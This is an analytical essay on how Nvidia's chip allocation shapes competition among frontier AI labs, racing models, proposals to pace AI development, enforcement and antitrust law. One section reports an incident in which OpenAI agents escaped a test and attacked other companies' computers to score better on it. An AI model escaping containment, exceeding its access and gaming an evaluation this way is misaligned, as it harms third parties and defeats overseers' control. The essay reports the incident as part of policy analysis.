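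The supplier can become dependent too. According to Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, SpaceX's entire AI business, including its computing leases, the coding tool Cursor and xAI's Grok models, had revenue of $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic alone will pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month, or $9.3 billion a quarter. SpaceX could still hurt Anthropic by ending the contract, but it would lose a great deal of revenue unless it quickly found another tenant.

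### How could anyone measure the effect of allocation?

Measuring how Nvidia's allocation affected concentration requires comparing similar labs that waited different lengths of time for chips, for reasons unrelated to their prospects. Counting labs before and after the shortage began would not isolate this effect, because investment, demand and the supply of custom chips all changed over the same period. Comparing xAI with Anthropic would not isolate it either, because they differ in much more than whose chips they use.

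Under Huang's exception to the queue for buyers whose sites are not ready, a construction delay at one company can move another company up for reasons unrelated to the quality of the labs that rent from the second company. An investigator could therefore compare labs whose cloud providers moved up this way with labs whose providers ordered similar equipment at about the same time but did not move up.

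Suppose two labs each expect 50,000 chips in January, but one gets its chips six months early. If the other lab rents 40,000 chips while it waits, it is only 10,000 short, and the allocation mainly affects its costs. If it can't rent any, and a year after its chips arrive it still has fewer customers or weaker models than the first lab, the allocation has had a lasting effect on competition.

There are too few frontier labs for a reliable comparison, so the investigator would have to include smaller developers, who may have a harder time finding chips to rent. The investigator would need the cloud providers' rental contracts as well as Nvidia's delivery records. When a place opens up, Nvidia may choose among several ready buyers and could favor the most promising, so the best cases are those where only one other buyer was ready.

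## Does spreading chips keep the labs racing?

Spreading scarce chips can change how hard labs compete even if it adds no new lab to the frontier. A lab with a close rival has more reason to buy computing power, and perhaps more reason to skimp on safety. If close rivalry raises spending on AI chips, Nvidia has another reason, besides its interest in bargaining with many buyers, to keep several strong labs in business.

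### How rivalry creates demand for chips

The economist Gordon Tullock built a simple model of such contests in his work on lobbying. Competitors spend money they can't recover to win a prize, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of total spending.

Suppose winning the AI market is worth V to every lab. If one lab spends x and its rivals spend y between them, its expected profit is

V × x ÷ (x + y) − x

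One more dollar raises its chance of winning by y ÷ (x + y)², so the lab keeps spending until V × y ÷ (x + y)² equals 1. When n identical labs all do this, each spends V(n − 1)/n², and their total spending is V(n − 1)/n. For a prize of 100:

| Labs | Each spends | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 25 | 50 |
| 3 | 22 | 67 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 |

Adding a second lab raises total spending by 50, while going from five labs to ten raises it by only 10. A chip supplier that wants labs to compete hard therefore needs a few strong labs more than it needs many labs.

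Winning may be worth more to one lab than to another. If it is worth v₁ to one lab and v₂ to the other, they spend v₁v₂/(v₁ + v₂) in total:

Two equal labs: 100 × 100 ÷ (100 + 100) = 50

Two unequal labs: 100 × 25 ÷ (100 + 25) = 20

In the second case the stronger lab spends 16, the weaker one spends 4, and the stronger lab wins four times out of five. Total spending falls partly because the labs have less at stake. Two equal labs that each valued winning at 62.5 would have the same total at stake as the unequal pair, and together they would spend about 31. Spending drops further, to 20, because the labs are unequal. The weaker lab sees little point in spending more, and the stronger one doesn't need to.

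Sending chips to a lab far behind the leaders intensifies the race only if the chips make it a serious contender. Suppose two labs already spend $50 between them. A third lab's first dollar then gives it about a 1 in 50 chance of winning. If winning is worth only $40 to that lab, the chance is worth about 80 cents, less than the dollar spent, so the lab stays out.

In a Tullock contest, labs spend only to beat each other. Real labs also buy chips to serve customers, so these figures overstate how much of Nvidia's demand comes from rivalry.

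Evidence from other industries is also less tidy than the contest suggests. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, compared British companies' patents with the strength of competition in their industries between 1973 and 1994. They found an inverted U, in which innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell. Suppose a leader earns 100 and a laggard earns nothing, while two level firms earn 40 each if they compete gently and 10 each if they compete fiercely:

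| | Gentle competition | Fierce competition |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from pulling ahead of a level rival | 60 | 90 |
| Gain from catching up with a leader | 40 | 10 |

Fierce competition spurs equally advanced firms to innovate but discourages those that have fallen behind. An even allocation of chips should therefore encourage research most when competition between equally advanced labs keeps their profits low. This pattern may not be universal, since Hashmi (2013) found a mildly negative relationship between competition and innovation in US data.

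A supplier's gain also depends on whether its customers compete on quality or price. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, modeled a company like OpenAI that sells the use of its AI model to two firms. The firms adapt the model with their own data and sell competing products, such as legal assistants. The supplier charges them for adapting the model and for each use of it. Firm 1's sales are

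d₁ = 1 − p₁ − a(p₁ − p₂) + q₁ + b(q₁ − q₂)

Here p is price, q is quality, a measures how readily customers switch to a cheaper product, and b measures how readily they switch to a better one. If b rises, both firms pay for more adaptation. They improve equally, so the last term stays at zero and neither takes customers from the other. A rise in b always increases the supplier's profit and reduces the firms' profits.

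Stronger price competition can help or hurt the supplier. Lower prices attract more users, but they make quality less profitable, so the firms spend less on adapting the model. The supplier is worse off if competition on quality was already strong.

Labs resemble these firms because they buy computing power both to improve their models and to serve users. Nvidia should therefore prefer a contest for the best model to a price war. But the supplier in this economic model has no limit on how much it can sell and sets its prices freely. Nvidia can't fill its existing orders and says it keeps to its quoted prices, so stronger demand brings it little extra revenue right away. It gains if the demand lasts until supply grows, or if it can charge more for the next generation of chips.

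### What rivalry does when chips are short

Suppose chips cost $1 each and Nvidia can make 40. In the contest for a prize of $100, two equal labs would order 50 chips in total, and five would order 80. With two labs, each would get 20 chips, and orders for 10 would go unfilled. With five, each would get 8, and orders for 40 would go unfilled. Adding rivals increases the number of unfilled orders, but the labs still have only 40 chips between them.

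During a shortage, Nvidia's allocation affects how close the labs are to one another in the race, while its suppliers' capacity limits how fast they can all advance. Moving chips from a leading lab to a trailing one can narrow the gap without increasing the industry's total computing power.

Labs still decide how much of their computing power to use for speed. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. This case is the closest match to a fixed supply of chips, and it implies that spreading the same chips across more labs could make development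 riskier.

But splitting the chips also slows research, because competing labs repeat each other's work. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of computing power. If one lab with 100 chips works at a pace of 10, then four labs with 25 chips apiece would each work at a pace of 5. To match the single lab's pace, each of the four would have to devote four times as large a share of its chips to research.

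Rivalry might push them that far. In Gan's main example, labs put 11 percent of their computing power into research when there are two labs and 50 percent when there are three. If the third lab's chips came from the other two labs' supply, each of the original two would have a third fewer chips but would use about three times as much computing power for research. This is a rough estimate, since Gan assumes that a new lab brings its own computing power, and labs with fewer chips might choose differently.

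Unfilled orders also affect later supply. If rivalry raises the forecasts Nvidia uses to plan supply, more chips will be available in later years, and every lab can then go faster. In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more resources per firm always bring forward the expected arrival of AGI, but the effect on risk depends on the number of firms. According to a University of Chicago Harris School article (2026), extra resources can leave room for safety work as well as speed when there are few firms, but they increase the risk when there are many. A growing supply of chips is therefore more dangerous in this model if a wide allocation has kept many labs in the race.

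### Do close rivals take less care?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how rivalry affects safety when several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random skill level between 0 and some maximum, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first. Its AI succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" toward that rival.

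When every team knows the others' skills, the most skilled team wins. Its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. To match the leader, the second team would have to cut its safety to 0.2, which would give it a 20 percent chance of an outcome worth 1. Letting the leader win is worth the same to the second team, because it gives a 40 percent chance of an outcome worth 0.5. If the lead were 0.1, the leader would have to cut its safety to 0.2 to stay ahead.

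The risk also depends on the number of teams and on what they know. These are the chances of disaster under the paper's formulas when enmity is 1 and the maximum skill is 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

With more teams, the leader is more likely to have a rival close behind. Knowing how close rivals are adds to the danger, because a team that sees its lead is small has a reason to cut corners. Armstrong and colleagues found one case in which extra teams don't add to the danger. If each team knows only its own skill, and skill matters much more than haste, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has many rivals.

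This model suggests that allocating chips evenly is dangerous because it shrinks the leader's margin. But its teams choose only once and can't react to one another, and their skill is assigned at random instead of depending on computing power.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models labs that buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. A lab's chance of winning is its share of total performance, much as in a Tullock contest. Making the labs more equal reduces safety if safety gets much harder as AI becomes more capable, which Jensen and colleagues think is more likely. A large enough discount on computing power for one lab makes disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can be careful without losing the race. A smaller discount can make disaster more likely than no discount.

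In the same model, more chips for everyone might make labs safer or less safe, depending on how much better performance adds to the risk. Suppose a lab has an 80 percent chance of avoiding a disaster, or odds of 4 to 1. It then doubles the computing power it uses for both safety and performance, and both improve with the square root of computing power. If each 1 percent gain in performance lowers the odds by 1.5 percent, the lab's chance of avoiding disaster falls to 77 percent. If each gain lowers the odds by only 0.5 percent, the chance rises to 83 percent.

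Gan's model covers the period between AI that can automate the engineering of new AI and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab that slows down gives safety research more time, but it may lose the market to a rival, and it bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. The table gives Gan's results for identical labs. Hazard is the monthly rate of danger added up over the whole period, so a cut of 5 percent lowers the total by 0.05:

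| Labs | Hazard cut needed to accept a month's delay | Computing power used for research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Gan did not estimate these figures from data. The 75 percent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that three labs would use half their computing power for research. For the table, Gan also assumed that adding a lab does not in itself add danger. If each lab does add danger, labs may do less research as their number grows, though total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated. Since the labs are always level, the results concern the number of labs, not how close they are.

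Close rivals might instead slow each other down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and can speed up or pause at any time. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, a disaster could end both firms' profits. Both firms race if the danger is low. If it is high, racing is no longer in their interest, and in between they could settle into either racing or restraint. Under restraint, a leader eventually pauses until safety research or its rival catches up, and two firms that are level pause together unless they are already far beyond what safety research can handle.

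Secrecy makes this restraint harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because firms can respond to a rival that speeds up only if they see it happen. When teams choose only once, they can't respond to each other, and not knowing rivals' skills lowers the risk.

Competition may also improve safety when accidents cost a company money. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds that competing firms that use an AI model generally spend more on preventing ordinary errors, such as a chatbot's bad advice, than would maximize their industry's profit. Having fewer accidents lowers a firm's costs and helps it take business from rivals. But competition also reduces profits, which can leave less money for safety. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, which may not cost a lab any money until a catastrophe happens.

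Role-playing games suggest how people may behave under such pressure. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which participants run governments and technology companies. Players running companies stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally, and teams often reached the most advanced AI at the same time. This is weak evidence because it rests on three facilitators' recollections and the players had nothing real at stake.

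### Would a leader use its lead for safety?

In several of these models, a secure leader acts safely because it is assumed to have no better use for its lead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the best team loses nothing by adding safety once it is sure to win. A real lab could use the same chips to serve customers or extend its lead. At the rents Google pays SpaceX, setting chips aside for safety work is expensive even for a lab with no rival.

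A lone lab would also have little reason to count harm to other people. By Gan's formula, it would accept a month's delay to cut the hazard by only 0.25 percent, as would several labs deciding together. But the formula includes only the labs' own losses. Suppose a catastrophe would cost the lab $1 trillion and everyone else $50 trillion. The lab would pay up to $10 billion to make the catastrophe one percentage point less likely, although the reduction would be worth $510 billion to society. If the lab chose speed instead, it could go faster with all the chips than any of several labs sharing them.

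Which lab leads also matters. Jensen and colleagues find that a subsidy usually reduces the danger if it goes to a lab that takes safety much more seriously than its rivals, but often increases it if the lab is only somewhat more serious. A supplier that wanted to reduce risk by choosing a leader would need to judge the labs very well, and Huang says Nvidia tries not to pick winners.

A dominant lab could be dangerous even if its AI worked as intended. Whoever controlled the lab might gain great power over governments and other companies, and customers would have no comparable model to switch to if the lab raised its prices or made a serious mistake. The race models leave out these harms, so they can't show that one strong leader is safer overall than several close rivals.

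### How close are the leading labs?

Several labs seem close enough to catch one another, though much of the public evidence is indirect. In Akimitsu's figures for July 2026, no model developer has more than 19 percent of the traffic on OpenRouter. OpenRouter's users can easily switch between models, so they would probably send much more of their traffic to a model that was far better than the rest at a similar price. But prices vary and many tasks don't need the best model, so developers can have similar shares of traffic even if their models differ in ability.

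The labs' demand for chips also suggests that they are racing. Google and Anthropic both rent GPUs from SpaceX and, according to Musk, may want more. Neither lab is behaving as if it had a secure lead. But growing use of AI could explain this demand equally well.

xAI may have fallen behind the others. In a Tullock contest, a lab with too little to gain stays out, and it would then do better to rent out its chips. SpaceX's rentals to xAI's competitors fit that pattern, though SpaceX may also have had technical reasons for them.

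Nvidia's allocation is unlikely to be the main reason the leading labs are close to each other, because Google and Anthropic reached the frontier largely without Nvidia's chips. The allocation probably matters more for keeping OpenAI level with those two.

Released models can also give a false picture of the gaps between labs, because labs have internal systems that the public can't see, as Fudenberg and Koh point out. Two labs that sell equally good models would look tied even if one had an unreleased model six months ahead.

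Chip deliveries take time to affect these gaps because a lab must first install the chips and train a model on them. Nvidia's first large shipments of Vera Rubin chips, in the autumn of 2026, will probably not change the gaps until 2027.

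## Does the chip supplier help or hinder agreements among labs to slow down?

A lab that slows down alone may lose customers to the others, even if every lab would rather go slower. The labs could avoid this by slowing down together. In autumn 2026 the heads of several frontier labs supported the idea of a pacing agreement, which would limit how fast labs develop more capable AI or set conditions on that development. Nvidia could affect such an agreement without joining it, because any lab that wanted to break it would need chips.

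### The call to pace the frontier

In July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a test and attacked other companies' computers, including Hugging Face's, to score better on it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the breach forced OpenAI to pause its training. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, then said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development." The same month, senior employees of several labs signed a statement in which they described intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone and asked the government to support a global effort.

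On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a plan for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI, and that more capable agents could repeat the July incident on a much larger scale within 6 to 12 months. The first step is for each lab to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do at once. The second is for labs in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. The third is coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei stresses that pacing does not mean halting training.

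Amodei would rather limit what models can do than how many chips the labs use. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) summarizes Amodei's preferred method as a series of checkpoints. For instance, a model able to break out of common test environments would need certified safety properties before release. He considers limits on training compute, the total calculation used to train a model, easier to get around. A lab could stay under such a limit and still make progress by finding more efficient methods.

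Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favorably the same day. Altman promised in a post that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*).

Critics doubted that the labs should control their own slowdown. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was about to sell shares to the public. Amodei had compared the outside evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf replied in a newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) accepted that the labs might be sincere but thought a slower pace would also suit them strategically.

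The request for help with antitrust law drew the most opposition. Amodei had asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" between labs. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the industry's wish for an exemption a ruse, and Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. Altman said the labs could start without an exemption. On 18 September four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), they argue that the companies agreed to slow down and that this would make the subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a lab slowing down on its own.

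By November the labs had moved from general support to specific measures, most of which a lab could adopt alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation that includes a speed limit on AI improving itself. Parekh reports that Anthropic began with a self-imposed wait of 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, although Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks.

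Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that each lab adopt "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A lab would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's loss figures, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Pretraining loss does not reflect the later stage of training, in which models learn skills such as writing code, so a lab could respect the limit and still improve its models at that stage.

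Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what pacing meant in practice. This is a problem for any agreement, since labs can't tell whether a competitor has broken a vague promise.

### What Nvidia's chief executive replied

Jensen Huang's remarks on pacing seem contradictory. In late summer he said companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, contrasts this with an interview released on 18 September, in which Huang put the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero and said the industry should go as fast as it can, regardless of anyone else. He added that the industry would never ship products before they were ready.

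Five days later, the journalist Ezra Klein asked Huang about the employees' letter, which by then had more than 1,300 signatures. Dina (2026), in *'Don't ship the product'*, reports that Huang told labs not to release products that weren't ready. If they had no way to contain their experiments, he said, "we have to shut the labs down." But he rejected the letter's premise, saying nobody was forcing labs to release anything before they had tested it. He also said it was new to him for chief executives to want exemptions from antitrust or product liability rules to slow down. Roach (2026), in *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'*, adds that Huang was open to regulation but called the labs' fears a distraction.

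In October a Bloomberg interviewer asked Huang whether Nvidia would stop supplying an irresponsible developer. "It's a hypothetical, but yes," he answered (The Straits Times, *Nvidia CEO says he would cut off buyers who build unsafe AI*, 2026). He said Nvidia would talk to the developer first, and would go only so far in judging what other companies did with a general-purpose technology.

These answers fit together if Huang thinks that safety is each lab's own responsibility. On that view, a lab with a dangerous product should hold it back, and the others can carry on. The labs complain that whoever holds back loses ground to competitors. In the race models, this happens without anyone ordering a lab to hurry, because even a small lead is enough to put a cautious lab at a serious disadvantage. Huang did not answer the labs' complaint when he said that no one was pushing them.

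### When would a promise to slow down hold?

If labs had to choose only once between slowing down and racing, each would do better by racing, whatever the others did. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Labs that face the same choice every year can do better by agreeing to slow down, because those that keep the agreement can respond when another lab breaks it.

Suppose five equal labs earn an extra $100 a year between them by holding back, so each gains $20. A lab that breaks the agreement takes the whole $100 for one year, after which everyone races and the extra earnings disappear. Whether this is worth doing depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the value today of a dollar received a year from now. Keeping the agreement is worth 20 + 20δ + 20δ² + …, or 20 ÷ (1 − δ). That is at least 100 if δ is at least 0.8. With n equal labs, the agreement holds if

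δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

| Labs | Each lab's yearly gain | Lowest discount factor at which the agreement holds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | $33 | 0.67 |
| 5 | $20 | 0.80 |
| 10 | $10 | 0.90 |

An agreement to slow down is harder to keep when there are more labs, because each has a smaller share to lose by cheating and the same prize to win. If Nvidia has kept extra labs at the frontier by spreading its chips, it has made such an agreement harder to keep.

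A lab will also discount the future heavily if it expects the contest to end soon. Suppose it would normally value a dollar received next year at 90 cents today, but sees a 20 percent chance each year that some lab wins outright. Its discount factor is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which is high enough to sustain an agreement among three labs but not four.

Fast detection makes the agreement much easier to keep. The "year" in this example is the time a lab can cheat before the others respond. A lab that values a dollar a year from now at 80 cents values a dollar three months from now at about 95 cents. If evaluators inside each lab could expose cheating within three months, 18 equal labs could keep the agreement, compared with five if detection took a year.

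The formula leaves out two features of AI that have opposite effects on whether an agreement holds. Part of the gain from slowing down is a lower risk of disaster, and a lab that cheats loses some of that gain rather than capturing it. That should make restraint easier than in an ordinary cartel, where companies keep output low to raise prices. But if self-improving AI gives the first lab to cheat a permanent lead, the others can never punish it, and the agreement fails however patient the labs are.

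### How extra chips change the temptation

A lab that breaks an agreement can take the whole prize only if it has enough computing power to pull away from the others. If a fixed supply of chips lets it take only 60 percent of the prize, five labs need a discount factor of 0.67 instead of 0.8. If extra chips let it stay ahead for two years before the others catch up, they need 0.89:

| What a cheating lab can take | Lowest discount factor for five labs |
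|---|---|
| 40% of the gain for one year | 0.50 |
| 60% for one year | 0.67 |
| All of it for one year | 0.80 |
| All of it for two years | 0.89 |

A supplier would help an agreement last by keeping allocations fixed, and would weaken it by sending more chips to a lab that broke it. Nvidia is unlikely to increase a lab's supply suddenly, because new orders wait behind earlier ones and the chips need a finished site. Renting is faster, as SpaceX could give Anthropic more than 300 megawatts of capacity within a month. A lab in a hurry would therefore probably try to rent from another owner of Nvidia's chips before ordering from Nvidia.

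A lab might not need new chips to break an agreement to slow down. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that labs publish audited figures on how they use their computing power and cap the share that goes into research on new capabilities. They estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a runaway period of AI improving AI, by about a year. In their example of a disclosure, a lab devotes 64 percent to such research. If a lab cut that share to 15 percent and then broke the agreement by switching back, it would have more than four times as much computing power for research without receiving any new chips. It would have to take chips away from serving customers, who might notice.

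Allocation also affects which lab is most tempted to break an agreement. Suppose four labs share the gains from restraint in proportion to their chips. If each has 25 percent, the agreement holds only if every lab's discount factor is at least 0.75. If they have 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, the smallest lab has the least to lose and will cheat unless its discount factor is at least 0.9. Sending chips to the smallest lab therefore makes the agreement easier to keep. An even allocation may be dangerous while labs are racing, because no lab has a safe lead, but useful once they want to stop.

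Nvidia could also weaken an agreement without favoring anyone. If labs slow down and cancel chip orders, those chips go to the next buyers in the queue, who may include developers outside the agreement. An agreement that changed how labs use their chips, but not how many they buy, would avoid this.

### What would a slowdown cost Nvidia?

Nvidia sells more when labs race, so it has an obvious reason to dislike pacing. The size of the loss depends on the kind of agreement:

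| Measure | What it limits | Likely effect on chip sales |
|---|---|---|
| Capability checkpoints | Release of certain models | Small |
| Waiting period | Use of a new model to build the next | Small if short |
| Limit on pretraining loss | Strength of a model after its first stage of training | Moderate, unless labs expand the later stage |
| Cap on capabilities research | Share of computing power | Depends on what else labs do with the chips |

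The shortage further limits the sales Nvidia would lose if labs slowed down. In the earlier example for next year, customers want 200 units of equipment and Nvidia can deliver 175. Suppose frontier labs account for half of this demand and cut capabilities research from 64 percent of their computing power to 15 percent. If they canceled orders for as many chips as this freed, demand would fall by 49 units, to 151. Nvidia would sell 24 fewer units, a loss of 14 percent. If they instead used half of the freed chips to serve customers, demand would fall by only 24.5 units, and Nvidia would still sell everything it could make.

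A chip shortage also reduces how much money labs lose by holding back. At the rate Anthropic pays SpaceX, 100,000 GPUs cost almost $780 million for six weeks. If Anthropic's training delay frees that many, it can use them to serve customers who have been hitting usage limits. This makes labs more likely to slow down, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether any one delay is sincere. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported the delay as part of Amodei's push for rules, but it could equally have been a sensible use of scarce chips.

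A long slowdown would threaten Nvidia much more if it began after chip supply caught up with demand. Nvidia has promised its suppliers $390 billion, close to two years of production costs at the revenue it expects next year, and a fall in orders would leave it paying for parts it could not sell. It has also guaranteed leases for OpenAI's site in Ohio, so a drop in OpenAI's revenue would make those guarantees riskier.

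Amodei's plan would also cost Nvidia sales in China. Parekh notes that Amodei wants no advanced chips to reach China, on the grounds that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead allows. Huang has argued for years that Nvidia should be able to sell there, and he may oppose the labs' campaign as much for this reason as out of any fear of lower sales in the United States.

Nvidia also has to weigh the cost of a disaster. Huang told Klein that companies that ship unsafe products face civil and possibly criminal liability, but he was talking about the labs, and a court would have more trouble blaming the maker of a general-purpose chip. Nvidia could still lose money if governments responded to a disaster by restricting data centers. Suppose a slowdown would cost Nvidia $100 billion, about 14 percent of next year's expected revenue, and a disaster would cost it $2 trillion. The slowdown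 would be worth it if it made a disaster at least 5 percentage points less likely. Someone who thinks the risk is already close to zero, as Huang seems to, would conclude that no slowdown could reduce it by that much.

Safety work also uses chips. Huang said that labs now put 80 percent of their effort into capability, that he expects more of it to go to testing, and that the computing power used for evaluation could grow tenfold. In Larsen and Dean's example, research on anything other than capabilities takes 4 percent of a lab's computing power. Ten times that amount would fill about three quarters of the gap left by a 15 percent cap. Nvidia therefore has little commercial reason to resist rules that require more testing, but a strong commercial reason to resist rules that reduce the total number of chips.

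### Could Nvidia enforce an agreement?

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield et al., 2024) argues that computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms because large data centers are hard to hide, chips can be counted and withheld from buyers, and very few companies make them. A government could use these features to see who is able to train powerful models, direct resources toward safer uses, and enforce its rules. The more recent essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* also treats the narrow supply chain as a significant source of leverage, though it is fairly pessimistic about restraint.

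Sara Hooker made the best-known case against relying on compute in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the link between a model's training compute and its risk is uncertain and keeps changing, partly because better methods let smaller models match larger ones. Sastry and colleagues themselves warned that badly designed controls could invade privacy and concentrate power. The danger of concentrating power is especially serious if the controller is a company that owns shares in some of the labs it would police.

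Huang was answering a hypothetical question in October, and he did not say who would decide that a developer was unsafe. Nvidia's record suggests that its threshold would be high. In August, the month after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Nvidia agreed to guarantee OpenAI's leases in Ohio. The guarantee gives Nvidia a reason to keep supplying OpenAI.

The evaluators whom Amodei wants inside every lab would be better placed to judge, since they would see how a lab trains its models. But as Karpf points out, they have no way to penalize a lab. A supplier could impose a penalty, but only if it committed in advance to act on the evaluators' findings. Otherwise it could penalize a lab it had no stake in and spare one that owed it money.

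Nvidia can observe only part of what labs do with its chips. It knows what it has shipped and usually which company bought it. Its engineers work closely with the labs, so they may learn a good deal about how particular models run. But Nvidia cannot tell from a shipment whether a chip will train a new model or answer customers' questions, and it may not know who rents the chip. If Nvidia used what its engineers learned to punish labs, the labs would stop giving those engineers access.

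Nvidia's records would be more useful for checking what labs report. Suppose an agreement caps capabilities research at 15 percent of a lab's accelerators, and a lab declares 100,000 accelerators and uses 15,000 of them for that research. If it also uses 20,000 undeclared accelerators for the same purpose, the real share is 29 percent. An auditor would miss this by looking only at the lab's own figures, but might catch it by comparing them with delivery records and rental contracts.

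Nvidia's threat to stop supplying a lab is more believable during a shortage, because Nvidia can sell the chips to someone else the same day. But a cutoff takes effect slowly, because the lab keeps the chips it already has. A lab that relies wholly on Nvidia and expects to double its computing power in a year would end the year with half of what it planned. If half of its computing power came from other chips and that half still doubled, it would end the year with three quarters of what it planned.

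Such a lab could also rent Nvidia's chips from a cloud provider. To prevent this, Nvidia would have to make its other customers refuse the lab too, including SpaceX, which earns billions of dollars a month from Anthropic. Google has its own accelerators, so Nvidia could do little to punish it. Nvidia could punish xAI and OpenAI severely, Anthropic moderately and Google hardly at all. This uneven enforcement might make an agreement less stable, because the labs most exposed to punishment would have reason not to sign.

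### What does antitrust law allow?

US law treats an agreement between competitors to produce less as one of the most serious antitrust offenses. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes many ways labs could cooperate on safety, from testing one another's models to sharing accident reports. Most of these do not limit what any lab sells, but an agreement to pause development when a model crosses a danger threshold does, so it directly raises the concern about restricting output.

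A safety motive may not protect an agreement to slow down from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to compete on price and argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider this defense because antitrust law is based on the assumption that competition is good, and it leaves exceptions to Congress. The labs' main argument for slowing down is also that competition is dangerous.

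The subscribers suing the labs still have to prove an agreement. Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly welcomed Amodei's essay, but that is not a promise to slow down by a particular amount. The measures that followed seem legally safer because each lab can adopt them by itself, as Anthropic did with its training delay. Pachocki's common limits are riskier, because if several labs announced the same limit after discussing it in public, a court might infer that they had agreed on it.

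Amodei's waiver might not be enough to protect the labs. Even if the Justice Department says it does not intend to sue, private plaintiffs such as the subscribers still could, so the labs would need a law. Felstead suggests modeling one on existing US laws that protect information sharing and joint research. The need for guidance has grown since 2024, when the US agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors.

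Bringing in Nvidia could make the labs' legal position worse. Competitors can break the law without speaking to each other if a company they all deal with coordinates them, which lawyers call a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a Texas cinema operator wrote to eight film distributors asking them to impose the same restrictions on cheaper cinemas, and each letter named all eight. The Supreme Court upheld a finding that the distributors had conspired, because each knew that the others had received the proposal and that it would work only if they all went along. Nvidia would play a similar role to the cinema operator if it told each lab that it would limit that lab's chips as long as the others accepted the same limit.

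The labs would run a different risk if they asked Nvidia to cut off a competitor that refused to slow down. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress designers refused to sell to shops that also stocked copies of their designs. The Supreme Court held the boycott illegal even if the copying was wrong, because private companies may not set up their own system of law enforcement. An agreement among labs to have Nvidia punish unsafe developers would look much like that boycott.

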